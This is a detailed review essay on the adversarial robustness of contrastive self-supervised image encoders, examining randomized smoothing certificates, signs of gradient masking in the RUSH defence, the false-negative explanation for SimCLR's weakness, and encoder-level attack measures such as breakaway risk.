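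3. An attack shorter than this distance leaves the image on the same side of the boundary, so more than half of the noisy copies still get class c.

The guaranteed safe ℓ2 radius, or certificate, is therefore

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25, a share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and a share of 0.99 gives 0.58. For any attack longer than this radius, there is some classifier with the same share p whose vote would change, so a better formula would require knowing more about the classifier. In practice, Cohen and colleagues estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which gave certificates with 99.9 percent confidence. They certified 49 percent of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

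The derivation does not use the original classifier's Lipschitz constant. Even a network with a very large constant can produce a robust vote if it usually classifies noisy images correctly. Ordinary training does not ensure that, because heavily noised photographs look nothing like the training images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. An encoder can help a smoothed classifier just by tolerating random noise, even if the encoder alone has no resistance to attack.

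### How RUSH adds noise

Pang and colleagues used ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from the same family as SimCLR's default encoder. They replaced Gaussian noise with uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3. The method has three stages.

1. Pretraining uses SimCLR's loss, with noise on one copy in each positive pair, and runs through the dataset 1,000 times.
2. A linear classifier then learns from noisy labelled images in 25 further passes. The encoder stays frozen apart from the biases in its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.
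3. To classify a new image, the model takes a vote over m noisy copies. Pang and colleagues tested m = 64 and m = 1. With m = 1 there is no real vote, but classification costs no more than with plain SimCLR.

The attacker has to deal with the noise too. At each step, PGD follows the gradient of

−log( (1/m) · Σ p(x + δᵢ) )

where p(x + δᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class for the i-th noisy copy. Averaging over noise is the right basic approach, since the attacker does not know which noise the model will draw. PGD took 20 steps unless stated otherwise.

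The results below are in percent. STL-10 is a ten-class dataset with many unlabelled images. An arrow separates the pretraining data from the data used to train and test the classifier.

| Data | m | Standard | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 87.9 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 86.4 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64 | 57.1 | 46.6 | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 55.3 | 42.5 | 40.2 |
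| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 64 | 73.7 | 53.3 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 1 | 72.0 | 49.4 | 53.4 |
| STL-10 unlabelled → STL-10 | 64 | 76.7 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| STL-10 unlabelled → STL-10 | 1 | 75.1 | 61.5 | 60.2 |

Taken at face value, these figures beat those of every adversarially trained model in the paper, including a much larger network that scored 66.5 percent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They also required no adversarial training. When Pang and colleagues replaced SimCLR with BYOL, which has no negative pairs, they still got 84.7 percent standard and 71.3 percent robust accuracy. The high scores therefore do not depend on pushing different images apart.

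### Separating the pretraining from the noise

The most informative experiment in the paper compares results with and without noise in pretraining and in the later stages, then repeats the comparison with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 labels. In the table below, "later noise" means noise both in training the classifier and in the vote, with m = 64. The last column is the relative drop, calculated from the two accuracies.

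| Pretraining | Noise in pretraining | Later noise | Standard | PGD | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | no | no | 92.6 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Contrastive | no | yes | 87.2 | 67.8 | 22% |
| Contrastive | yes | yes | 87.8 | 77.5 | 12% |
| Supervised | no | no | 87.6 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Supervised | no | yes | 65.4 | 37.6 | 43% |
| Supervised | yes | yes | 63.6 | 51.0 | 20% |

The rows without noise test natural robustness directly, and both encoders fail. One encoder could still be slightly more robust than the other, since an attack that reduces both to about zero accuracy would hide a small difference. A weaker attack might have revealed it, but the paper gives no results for the noise-free encoders at smaller attack budgets.

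When noise is added only after pretraining, the contrastive encoder does much better than the supervised one. The biggest difference is in standard accuracy, which for a smoothed classifier means accuracy on unattacked images with the model's own noise added. The contrastive encoder reached 87.2 percent despite being pretrained without this noise, compared with 65.4 percent for the supervised encoder. This is evidence that the contrastive encoder tolerates random noise well, which smoothing requires. It is much weaker evidence about the encoder's Lipschitz constant, because an encoder's output can change little under random noise but sharply in the direction an attacker would choose.

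The difference in standard accuracy also explains most of the gap under attack when both encoders had noise throughout. If the supervised model had lost the same share of its accuracy as the contrastive one, it would have scored 56.1 percent instead of 51.0, so only about 5 of the 26.5 points between the models come from its larger relative drop. Without noise in pretraining, more of the gap remains unexplained. With the same relative drop as the contrastive model, the supervised model would have scored about 51 percent instead of 37.6.

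The comparison keeps the dataset, the noise and the voting rule the same, but more than the pretraining objective may have changed. The supervised encoder's standard accuracy is low, at 87.6 percent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trained a wider network on CIFAR-10 labels to 95 percent. Pang and colleagues describe 1,000 passes with strong crops and colour changes for the contrastive encoder, but do not describe how they trained the supervised one. If it had fewer passes or milder alterations, either could account for its poor tolerance of noise. Oddly, adding noise to supervised pretraining lowered accuracy on noisy images from 65.4 to 63.6 percent, though training with noise should help. A fair control would give the supervised encoder the same alterations and enough training to match the contrastive encoder's standard accuracy.

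Pang and colleagues also present two-dimensional maps in which an attack seems to shift the supervised encoder's representations further than the contrastive encoder's. They made the maps with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbours together but distorts distances, so the maps are weak evidence of how far the representations moved.

### Signs of gradient masking

Noise can make a model look robust by making it hard to attack well. A gradient computed for one draw of the noise may be useless for the next, so an attack that uses single draws may not make steady progress. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws, as the RUSH attack does. Athalye and colleagues used this and related techniques on nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six completely and one partly. Croce and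 Hein later tested six models with randomized defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found robust accuracies between 6 and 38 points lower than the original papers had reported.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with full access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
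- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

RUSH clearly shows the second sign. Pang and colleagues used PGD to make adversarial images for ACL, an adversarially trained contrastive model, and tested RUSH on them. RUSH's accuracy was 62.3 percent, compared with 77.8 percent on images made for RUSH itself. Images made for Data AUG, an adversarially trained supervised network, reduced it to 64.3 percent. Pang and colleagues state that every model did worst against attacks designed for it, which is true of ACL and Data AUG but not of RUSH.

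An attacker with full access to RUSH could use the adversarial images made to attack ACL. RUSH's robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most about 62 percent, and its lead over Data AUG's 59.9 percent shrinks from 18 points to little more than two. The true figure is probably lower, since some images that survive one attack will fail under another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, recommends counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack, and checking that transferred images cause fewer errors than direct attacks.

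The transferred images also undermine RUSH's ℓ2 results. The attack on ACL moved each image an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74, so the same images fall within an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. Accuracy at that budget should therefore also be at most about 62 percent, rather than the 77.6 percent that Pang and colleagues reported after 20 steps. They had taken the closeness of that figure to the ℓ∞ result as a sign of consistent robustness.

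There is a similar problem at larger budgets. Pang and colleagues also tried a simpler PGD attack that ignores the noise and computes gradients on the image as it is. After 80 steps, the model with m = 64 had these accuracies:

| ℓ∞ budget | Attack averages over noise | Attack ignores noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 78.3 | 86.1 |
| 16/255 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| 32/255 | 56.7 | 32.5 |

At 8/255 and 16/255, averaging makes the attack stronger, as it should. At 32/255 the simpler attack is stronger by 24 points, so the averaged attack missed adversarial examples for at least 24 percent of the test images. One possible reason is that gradients computed without noise are consistent from step to step, while the averaged gradients are still random enough that successive steps partly cancel. We can't infer from either attack how strong a well-tuned one would be. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker could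 turn every image the same uniform grey, and accuracy would fall to chance. The experiments use only much smaller budgets, so they do not check for the third sign.

AutoAttack's results are suspicious as well. Its four attacks include two improved versions of PGD, so it should normally leave lower accuracy than plain PGD, but in five of the seven RUSH comparisons it left higher accuracy. The most likely explanation is that Pang and colleagues used AutoAttack's standard version, which Croce and Hein had designed for models without randomness. AutoAttack has a separate mode for randomized models, which uses only its two PGD variants and averages over 20 draws. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found the same pattern in a different randomized defence, where standard AutoAttack did much worse than a plain averaged attack, even with gradients averaged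 over ten draws. RUSH's 79.5 percent under AutoAttack therefore adds little to the PGD result.

The model's accuracy also rose with more PGD steps. At 8/255, it went from 77.5 percent after 20 steps to 78.0 after 40 and 78.3 after 80, and at 16/255 it went from 67.5 to 68.8 and 69.7. Pang and colleagues suggest that a small budget needs few steps, so extra ones make no difference. That would explain constant accuracy but not a rise. However, the rise at 8/255 is less than a point and could be partly chance, so this is much weaker evidence of masking than the results with transferred images.

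The effect of the noise level is harder to interpret. These are the CIFAR-10 results with m = 64:

| Noise range | Standard | PGD | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 88.9 | 26.1 | 71% |
| ±0.3 | 87.8 | 77.4 | 12% |
| ±0.5 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 4% |
| ±0.7 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 0.6% |

Real smoothing should produce a trend in this direction, because wider noise makes the vote shift more slowly as the image changes. But wider noise also makes the attacker's gradient less reliable for a fixed number of draws, which would produce the same trend. The attack removes over a quarter of the best adversarially trained models' accuracy, so it is hard to believe that it lowers this model's by only half a point. Testing the model with ±0.7 noise on the attack images made for ACL would be an easy check, but the paper reports transferred attacks only for its default model.

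The experiments also don't show whether 64 draws were enough for the attacker. Pang and colleagues varied m from 1 to 128 and found that robust accuracy levelled off at about 77 percent from m = 16. But m sets both the number of votes and the number of draws used for each gradient, so the defence and the attack improved together. A useful test would keep the number of votes at 64 and give the attacker hundreds or thousands of draws. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends fixing the noise to one known value and checking that attacks then succeed.

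Redrawing the noise can even help an attacker who can try again. Suppose the version with m = 1 misclassifies an attacked image on 20 percent of draws. An attacker who submits the image ten times gets at least one error with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) showed that randomness can increase vulnerability to repeated attacks in this way, and that defences often stay robust without it.

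Passing all these checks would not prove that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a method that adds learned noise inside a network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, it appeared to raise an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 50.9 to 60.6 percent. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy was 44.5 percent, so the noise had made the network less robust. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences whose inventors had already tried to design attacks against them. They concluded that attacks must be carefully tuned to each defence and that no automatic procedure can replace this tuning.

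These doubts also apply to the comparison between contrastive and supervised pretraining. The relative drops of 12 and 20 percent come from the same kind of attack, which may have worked better on one encoder than on the other. Pang and colleagues did not test the supervised version on transferred images, so part of the contrastive encoder's apparent advantage could come from its gradients being less useful to the attack.

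### What the noise can guarantee

A certificate would settle such doubts because it holds against every attack. Pang and colleagues mention smoothing's guarantees but report no certified accuracy, and the method could not have provided any at 8/255.

The longest attack within the budget has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about ten times the noise's standard deviation of 0.173. If the noise were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, certifying that radius would require Φ⁻¹(p) to be about 10, so fewer than one noisy copy in 10²³ could get a different class. A vote over 64 copies is far too small to establish this. Even if all 64 agree, one can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that p is at least 0.898. The certified radius would then be 0.22, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ budget of about 1/255.

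For uniform noise the guarantee is much smaller. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, give the certified ℓ∞ radius for noise between −λ and λ in d dimensions:

R = 2λ · ( 1 − (3/2 − p)^(1/d) )

The formula has a geometric meaning. The noisy copies of an image fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and an attack shifts the cube. Only copies in the overlap between the old and new cubes are sure to keep their votes. If the attack moves every pixel value by ε, the overlap is a fraction (1 − ε/2λ)^d of the cube. The vote is safe as long as class c's share stays above one half after it loses copies.

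With λ = 0.3, d = 3,072 and a unanimous vote (p = 1), R is about 0.00014, or 0.035/255. The budget in the RUSH experiments, 8/255, is about 230 times larger. At that budget, the two cubes overlap in only about 2 × 10⁻⁷² of their volume, so without some assumption about the network, the votes on the original image give essentially no information about the votes on the attacked one.

Wider noise would not solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that uniform noise between −b and b can never certify an ℓ∞ radius above 2b/d for all classifiers. To reach 8/255 on CIFAR-10, b would have to exceed 48, when the whole range from black to white is 1. Uniform noise is also a poor choice against ℓ∞ attacks, although Pang and colleagues call it reasonable. Yang and colleagues found that it works best against ℓ1 attacks, and that noise spread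 evenly in all directions, such as Gaussian noise, certifies more ℓ∞ robustness. They also prove that, for any noise distribution, the ℓ∞ radius that vote shares alone can certify shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d as images get larger.

None of this proves that RUSH is fragile, because a certificate has to hold for every classifier that would produce the same votes, and a real network may be much more robust than the worst of them. As an extreme example, no attack can change the answer of a classifier that calls every image a cat, but the formula for uniform noise still certifies it only up to 0.035/255. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) defines this shortfall as the difference between the certificate and the best guarantee possible with complete knowledge of the classifier. One way to narrow it is to collect votes under several kinds of noise, which reveals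 more about the classifier.

Without a certificate, RUSH's robust accuracy could in principle be anywhere from zero upwards. The images made for ACL rule out 77.8 percent because they are actual adversarial examples within the budget.

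## A controlled comparison in which contrastive encoders were weaker

The supervised and contrastive encoders in the RUSH experiments are hard to compare because the supervised one may have had milder image alterations or fewer training passes. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues matched these conditions much more closely in *On Higher Adversarial Susceptibility of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2022; revised version at AAAI 2023) and found that the contrastive encoders were weaker under attack. They attribute the weakness to false negatives, the pairs of same-class images that the contrastive loss pushes apart, and tested this explanation by removing suspected false negatives during pretraining.

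### CIFAR-10 encoders trained under similar conditions

Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 encoders for 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over repeated training runs, 20 for each method in the 2022 version. They compared three training methods:

- Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier on labels.
- Supervised contrastive learning (SupCon), which uses labels to choose the pairs. All images of a class are positives for one another, and only images from other classes are negatives.
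- SimCLR, which uses no labels.

The comparison between SupCon and SimCLR is the cleanest of the three. SupCon chooses pairs by label, which removes the false negatives while keeping a contrastive loss, as Ghofrani and colleagues also point out. It also had the same image alterations as SimCLR. According to an appendix to the 2022 version, the cross-entropy network had the same crops, flips and greyscale conversion but weaker colour changes, with brightness varying by up to 10 percent instead of 40. In that version the network also had only 500 training passes.

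Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, the cross-entropy encoder kept 18.6 percent accuracy, SupCon 24.3 percent and SimCLR 13.7 percent. SimCLR also did worse than SupCon under every other attack:

| Attack | ℓ∞ budget | SupCon | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.5 | 92.7 |
| AutoAttack | 1/255 | 24.3 | 13.7 |
| AutoAttack | 2/255 | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| PGD, 4 steps | 1/255 | 29.5 | 20.1 |
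| PGD, 4 steps | 4/255 | 16.3 | 9.6 |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 38.8 | 26.8 |
| FGSM | 16/255 | 31.8 | 13.4 |

SimCLR's slightly lower standard accuracy does not explain the difference, because AutoAttack at 1/255 also removed a larger share of its accuracy, 85 percent compared with 75 percent for SupCon. A contrastive loss is evidently not a weakness in itself, since SupCon also uses one and beat cross-entropy by 5.7 points. That gap is larger than the 4.9 points between cross-entropy and SimCLR, so the size of the supervised advantage depends heavily on which supervised encoder SimCLR is compared with.

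None of these encoders is robust in practice. At the usual budget of 8/255, both PGD and AutoAttack reduced the supervised and the contrastive encoder to 0.0 percent accuracy. Pang and colleagues' noise-free encoders did just as badly. Under AutoAttack, the difference between the methods appeared only at budgets of 2/255 or 1/255.

FGSM greatly overstates robustness here. At 8/255 it left SimCLR with 26.8 percent accuracy, nearly twice what AutoAttack left at 1/255. Gupta and colleagues chose FGSM because they reasoned that a weak attack is better for comparing how sensitive two models are. That is reasonable for a comparison, but the resulting accuracies are a poor measure of how often either model could resist a competent attacker. Even four-step PGD missed many adversarial examples, leaving SimCLR with 9.6 percent accuracy at 4/255, while AutoAttack left 4.3 percent at only 2/255.

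The supervised encoder also did better in the other two norms, although some of the numbers are doubtful. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, its accuracy under PGD was 25.4 percent, and the contrastive encoder's was 21.1. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, one table in the paper lists 24.8 percent for the supervised encoder and 17.1 for the contrastive one, while another lists 18.4 and 8.3. The lower pair is more credible. An ℓ∞ attack of 1/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of at most √3,072/255 ≈ 0.22, so AutoAttack's images at 1/255 also fall within the ℓ2 budget, and the contrastive encoder's true accuracy at that budget can't be much above 13.7 percent. The ℓ1 figures are probably too high for the same reason, since AutoAttack's images are at most 12.05 away in ℓ1 distance.

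### Public ImageNet and video models

For ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues tested networks that other groups had already trained. Those networks differ in more than their training objective, so they are weaker evidence about its effect. The 2022 version has these accuracies for ResNet-50:

| Encoder | Standard | FGSM, 0.25/255 | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.7 | 38.2 | 28.2 | 0.65 | 11.3 |
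| SwAV | 75.3 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| SimCLR | 69.0 | 24.3 | 10.9 | 0.24 | 5.2 |

SwAV is the more informative comparison because its standard accuracy is almost the same as the supervised model's. Under PGD at 0.25/255, it gave less than half as many correct answers as the supervised model. But saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase a change that small, which is a quarter of one brightness step. At one whole step, PGD left every model below 1 percent accuracy. The ImageNet results therefore measure differences in sensitivity among models that all fail against realistic attacks.

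The 2023 version adds MoCoV3 (a later form of MoCo), BYOL and DINO. Gupta and colleagues found that MoCoV3, like SimCLR and SwAV, lost a much larger share of its accuracy than the supervised model did. BYOL and DINO, which use no negative pairs, were more robust than SimCLR and MoCoV3. BYOL also roughly matched the supervised model on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur. Gupta and colleagues took these results as further evidence against negative pairs.

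Later measurements of public ResNet-50 models do not fit that pattern. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, repeated the FGSM test at 0.25/255 and found almost the same accuracies as the earlier test had for SimCLR (24.3 percent) and the supervised model (38.8 percent). BYOL did match the supervised model, at 39.4 percent. But MoCoV3, which uses negative pairs, scored higher than both at 42.7 percent, and DINO, which doesn't use them, kept only 24.7 percent.

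The type of network may account for some of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues' collection included vision transformers, and when Çağatan and colleagues tested small transformers instead of ResNets, DINO kept 51.4 percent and MoCoV3 only 34.6 percent. If the order of two methods reverses with the type of network, whether a method uses negative pairs can't be the main factor determining that order.

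The gap was larger in video classification. Gupta and colleagues compared 18-layer networks that recognise human actions, one supervised and two pretrained with the contrastive video methods TCLR and CVRL. They tested the networks on two standard collections of short clips, UCF101 and HMDB51, using AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Dataset | Encoder | Standard | AutoAttack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
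| UCF101 | Supervised | 59.4 | 12.6 | 79% |
| UCF101 | TCLR | 75.5 | 4.0 | 95% |
| UCF101 | CVRL | 60.2 | 3.7 | 94% |
| HMDB51 | Supervised | 24.8 | 6.2 | 75% |
| HMDB51 | TCLR | 47.6 | 2.0 | 96% |
| HMDB51 | CVRL | 35.2 | 1.7 | 95% |

The contrastive models were more accurate on unaltered clips and less accurate on attacked ones, so they were less robust by either measure. On UCF101, CVRL and the supervised model were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy on unaltered clips, but the supervised model classified more than three times as many attacked clips correctly.

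### From false negatives to nearby boundaries

Gupta and colleagues explain the gap in three steps.

1. Without labels, the loss pushes apart images of the same class as well as images of different classes. It therefore spreads individual images evenly over the sphere instead of gathering each class into a cluster.
2. An even spread leaves little room between the classes.
3. Many images then lie close to a decision boundary, where a small attack can push them across.

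False negatives are common on CIFAR-10. The training batches had 1,024 images, so each altered copy had 2,046 negatives, of which about 205, or one in ten, belonged to its own class. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the share is about one in a thousand. The influence of false negatives may not fall as steeply, because a low temperature concentrates the loss on the most similar negatives, which are more likely to show the same kind of object.

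Even so, false negatives are neither necessary nor sufficient for an even spread. SwAV has no false negatives, but it still spreads images out by filling its clusters equally. Gupta and colleagues point out that SwAV would be equivalent to SimCLR if it had as many clusters as images. Its weakness under attack is therefore evidence against even spreading, not against false negatives. CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, using a contrastive loss that makes no allowance for false negatives. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) argues that the shape of CLIP's representation space partly compensates for them. CLIP's representations are not centred on the origin, which makes it easier for the model to give an intermediate response when two images might or might not match.

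The argument for the second step is that the sphere has a fixed surface area, so if one class's region expands, another's must shrink. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a region will expand only far enough to include its false negatives, which therefore end up near its edge. They present this as a lemma but explain it informally rather than proving it. A supervised encoder has to divide the same sphere among the same classes, so the limit on area alone doesn't distinguish the two methods.

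Area is also a poor guide to distance in high dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so dividing the sphere equally among classes would give shares 5,000 times as large as dividing it equally among images. SimCLR's loss operates on a sphere in 128 dimensions, where a round patch covering a tenth of the surface has an angular radius of about 84 degrees, and one covering a 50,000th has a radius of about 69 degrees. The radii therefore differ by only about a fifth.

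There is a better argument for the same conclusion. Suppose two classes fill opposite halves of this sphere without overlapping, and their images are spread perfectly evenly. The boundary between them is then an equator, and most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. Nearly every image would therefore be close to the boundary, at an average distance of about 0.07. If the two classes were instead tight clusters at opposite poles, every image would be about 1 from the boundary.

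However, real contrastive encoders are far from perfectly uniform. Gupta and colleagues divided the average distance between images of different classes by the average distance between images of the same class. The ratio was 1.19 for SimCLR and 1.98 for SupCon, so SimCLR did separate the classes less.

A simple model helps convert these ratios into distances from a boundary. In the model, ten equally common classes form round clusters of equal size, and all vectors have length 1 and average to zero. The average squared distance is w² within a class and b² between classes, and the measured ratio is treated as b/w.

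1. Two vectors picked at random have an average squared distance of 2. They belong to the same class a tenth of the time, so 0.1w² + 0.9b² = 2.
2. The centres of two classes are √(b² − w²) apart.
3. The boundary runs halfway between the centres, so a typical image is r = ½√(b² − w²) away from it.

r is about 0.39 for a ratio of 1.19 and about 0.63 for a ratio of 1.98. So if the two encoders were equally steep, SupCon's typical image could withstand a perturbation about 1.6 times as large. This advantage is substantial but much smaller than the difference between 0.07 and 1 in the extreme case.

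In the model, with round clusters in 128 dimensions, almost no image would lie far enough from its cluster's centre to cross a boundary, so even the encoder with a ratio of 1.19 would classify nearly every image correctly. But SimCLR misclassified 7.3 percent of unaltered images, so its clusters must stretch towards one another in some directions. The images in those stretched parts are probably the easiest to attack, but the ratio, as an average over all pairs, gives little information about them.

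The third step is plausible, and other researchers have proposed similar mechanisms. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that negative pairs can push an unaltered image out of its own class and towards or across a boundary. It proposes applying this repulsion only when both images in a pair have the same predicted class. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites work that attributes adversarial vulnerability to classes lying too close together in representation space.

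But the safe radius in the margin guarantee also depends on the Lipschitz constant K, which the distance ratio doesn't measure because it compares only unaltered images. SupCon had a ratio of 1.98, yet AutoAttack at 2/255 reduced its accuracy from 95.5 to 11.5 percent. Wider separation may explain why SupCon did better than SimCLR, but it is far from enough to make an encoder robust.

### Removing suspected false negatives

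If false negatives cause the weakness, removing them should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues' method, adaptive false negative cancellation, uses similarity to identify likely false negatives without labels. For each image in the batch, it removes every negative whose cosine similarity to that image exceeds a threshold. Similarities mean little early in training, so the best version starts with a threshold of 0.99 and gradually lowers it to 0.7. The method adds minimal computation.

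They compared it with two earlier methods, which other researchers had designed to raise standard accuracy. False Negative Cancellation (FNC) uses a fixed threshold and also selects a set number of the most similar images. Incremental False Negative Detection (IFND) clusters the images and treats the clusters as provisional labels. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Pretraining | Standard | FGSM, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
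|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.7 | 26.8 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| SimCLR + FNC | 94.9 | 28.6 | 14.7 | 6.6 |
| SimCLR + IFND | 95.1 | 29.2 | 15.1 | 7.1 |
| SimCLR + fixed threshold, 0.9 | 93.1 | 30.1 | 17.4 | 7.5 |
| SimCLR + adaptive threshold, 0.9 to 0.5 | 93.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 8.6 |
| SimCLR + adaptive threshold, 0.99 to 0.7 | 93.5 | 33.6 | 19.3 | 8.7 |
| SupCon | 95.5 | 38.8 | 24.3 | 11.5 |

The best version raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7 to 19.3 percent, slightly above the cross-entropy encoder's 18.6. Gupta and colleagues report that it closed 58 percent of the gap to SupCon at 1/255 and 72 percent at 2/255. The accuracies in their table give smaller shares, 53 percent at 1/255, calculated as (19.3 − 13.7)/(24.3 − 13.7), and 61 percent at 2/255. By either calculation, changing the choice of negatives closed more than half of the gap without adversarial training.

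This is the best evidence for the false-negative explanation, because it comes from an intervention and not just from comparing models that differ in many ways. However, FNC and IFND target the same false negatives, and both brought standard accuracy to within a point of SupCon's, which suggests that they identified many same-class images correctly. Yet they raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 by only 1.0 and 1.4 points. If false negatives were the main cause of the weakness, these methods should have helped more.

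Gupta and colleagues offer a possible reason. Instead of only removing a suspected false negative, an algorithm can treat it as a positive, pulling the two images together. Many of these guesses are wrong early in training, and they found that treating the images as positives then harms robustness. However, they describe their own method inconsistently. They write that it avoids such attraction, but the definition accompanying their loss adds every image above the threshold to the positives. It is therefore unclear whether the gain comes from less repulsion or more attraction.

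Removing the most similar negatives also changes the loss in a way unrelated to class. At a low temperature, those negatives produce most of the repulsion, so removing them weakens it, much as raising the temperature would. An informative control would use the labels to remove only same-class negatives, without adding positives, and compare the result with removing equally similar images from other classes. SupCon can't serve as this control because it removes false negatives and also adds same-class positives.

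The gains in robustness don't simply follow standard accuracy. The 2022 version includes two variants, which Gupta and colleagues call the precision and recall strategies. Under four-step PGD at 1/255, the precision strategy raised SimCLR's accuracy from 20.1 to 26.1 percent. The recall strategy raised it to 24.9 percent, even though it lowered standard accuracy from 92.7 to 91.5 percent.

### A later test of class distances

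If poor class separation explains vulnerability in general, encoders whose classes are further apart should lose less accuracy under attack. Çağatan and colleagues tested this on eight publicly available pretrained ResNet-50 encoders, seven self-supervised and one supervised. They adapted each encoder to CIFAR-10, once with a linear probe and once with fine-tuning, and then measured distances within and between the ten classes. They found no meaningful correlation between these distances and robustness.

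The linear probes also give mixed evidence on whether negative pairs make encoders less robust. Under FGSM, the supervised encoder lost the smallest share of its accuracy, 53 percent, which agrees with Gupta and colleagues' main result on CIFAR-10. SimCLR lost 58 percent. BYOL and DINO lost more, 67 and 71 percent, although neither has false negatives.

This null result counts against class distance as a general explanation, but it doesn't overturn the controlled comparison. The eight encoders were trained on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10, and they differed not only in class distance but also in image augmentations, training length and extra components. Any of these differences could hide a real effect of class distance. With only eight models, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

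## Measuring how far an attack moves the representation

Accuracy under attack depends on both the encoder and the classifier applied to its output, but the claim that contrastive pretraining lowers the Lipschitz constant concerns only the encoder. A more direct test is to attack the encoder alone and measure how far its representations move. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, developed several such tests and compared six self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders with a supervised one. No encoder did best on every measure. For every encoder, a long enough attack moved the typical representation further than the distance between the representations of almost any two unrelated images.

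### Attacks on the encoder alone

An ordinary attack changes the image so that the classifier's loss rises. Petrov and Kwiatkowska replaced the loss with the distance d between the representations of the attacked and original images. Their many-step attack, U-PGD (the U stands for "unsupervised"), repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇d(f(xₜ), f(x))))

where α is the step size and Π keeps the image within the budget, as in PGD. The attack can't start at x itself, because the distance there is zero, its minimum, and the gradient gives no useful direction. U-PGD therefore starts from a random point within the budget. The one-step version, U-FGSM, adds a tiny change before computing the gradient. There is also a targeted version, which steps the other way to bring the representation as close as possible to that of another image.

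Each attack gives a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. If it moves an image by 0.2 and the representation by 3, the constant is at least 15. That number means little by itself because it depends on the scale of the encoder's outputs. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore compare the shift with the distances between the representations of unattacked images. Their "universal quantile" is the share of image pairs whose representations are no further apart than the attack's shift. Halving the outputs halves both the shift and these distances, so the quantile doesn't change. For targeted attacks, they report how much of the original distance to the target remains.

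### Breakaway risk and overlap risk

Some parts of the representation space are more crowded than others, so a shift that is harmless for one image may carry another past its neighbours. Breakaway risk takes this into account. It is the probability, for two randomly drawn images x and x′, that the attack causing the largest shift in x puts it nearer to x′ than to its own original:

P( d(f(x̂), f(x′)) < d(f(x̂), f(x)) )

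where x̂ is the attacked copy of x. Suppose a dataset has four images and the encoder outputs two numbers for each:

| Image | Original | Attacked | Shift | Other images now nearer | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 3.0 | B | 33% |
| B | (4, 0) | (5, 0) | 1.0 | none | 0% |
| C | (4, 3) | (4, 1) | 2.0 | B | 0% |
| D | (0, 3) | (−6, 9) | 8.5 | none | 100% |

Four images make 12 ordered pairs, and in two of them the attacked image is nearer to the other image than to its own original, so the breakaway risk is 2/12, or 17 percent. Nearest-neighbour accuracy, a related measure, is the share of attacked images that are still closest to their own original, which here is 50 percent.

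Images C and D show why one measure is not enough. C moves less than the distance between any two originals, yet it ends up nearer to B than to its own original. D moves much further than the distance between any two originals, but its own original is still the nearest, so it adds nothing to the breakaway risk. An encoder can therefore have a low breakaway risk and a very large Lipschitz constant.

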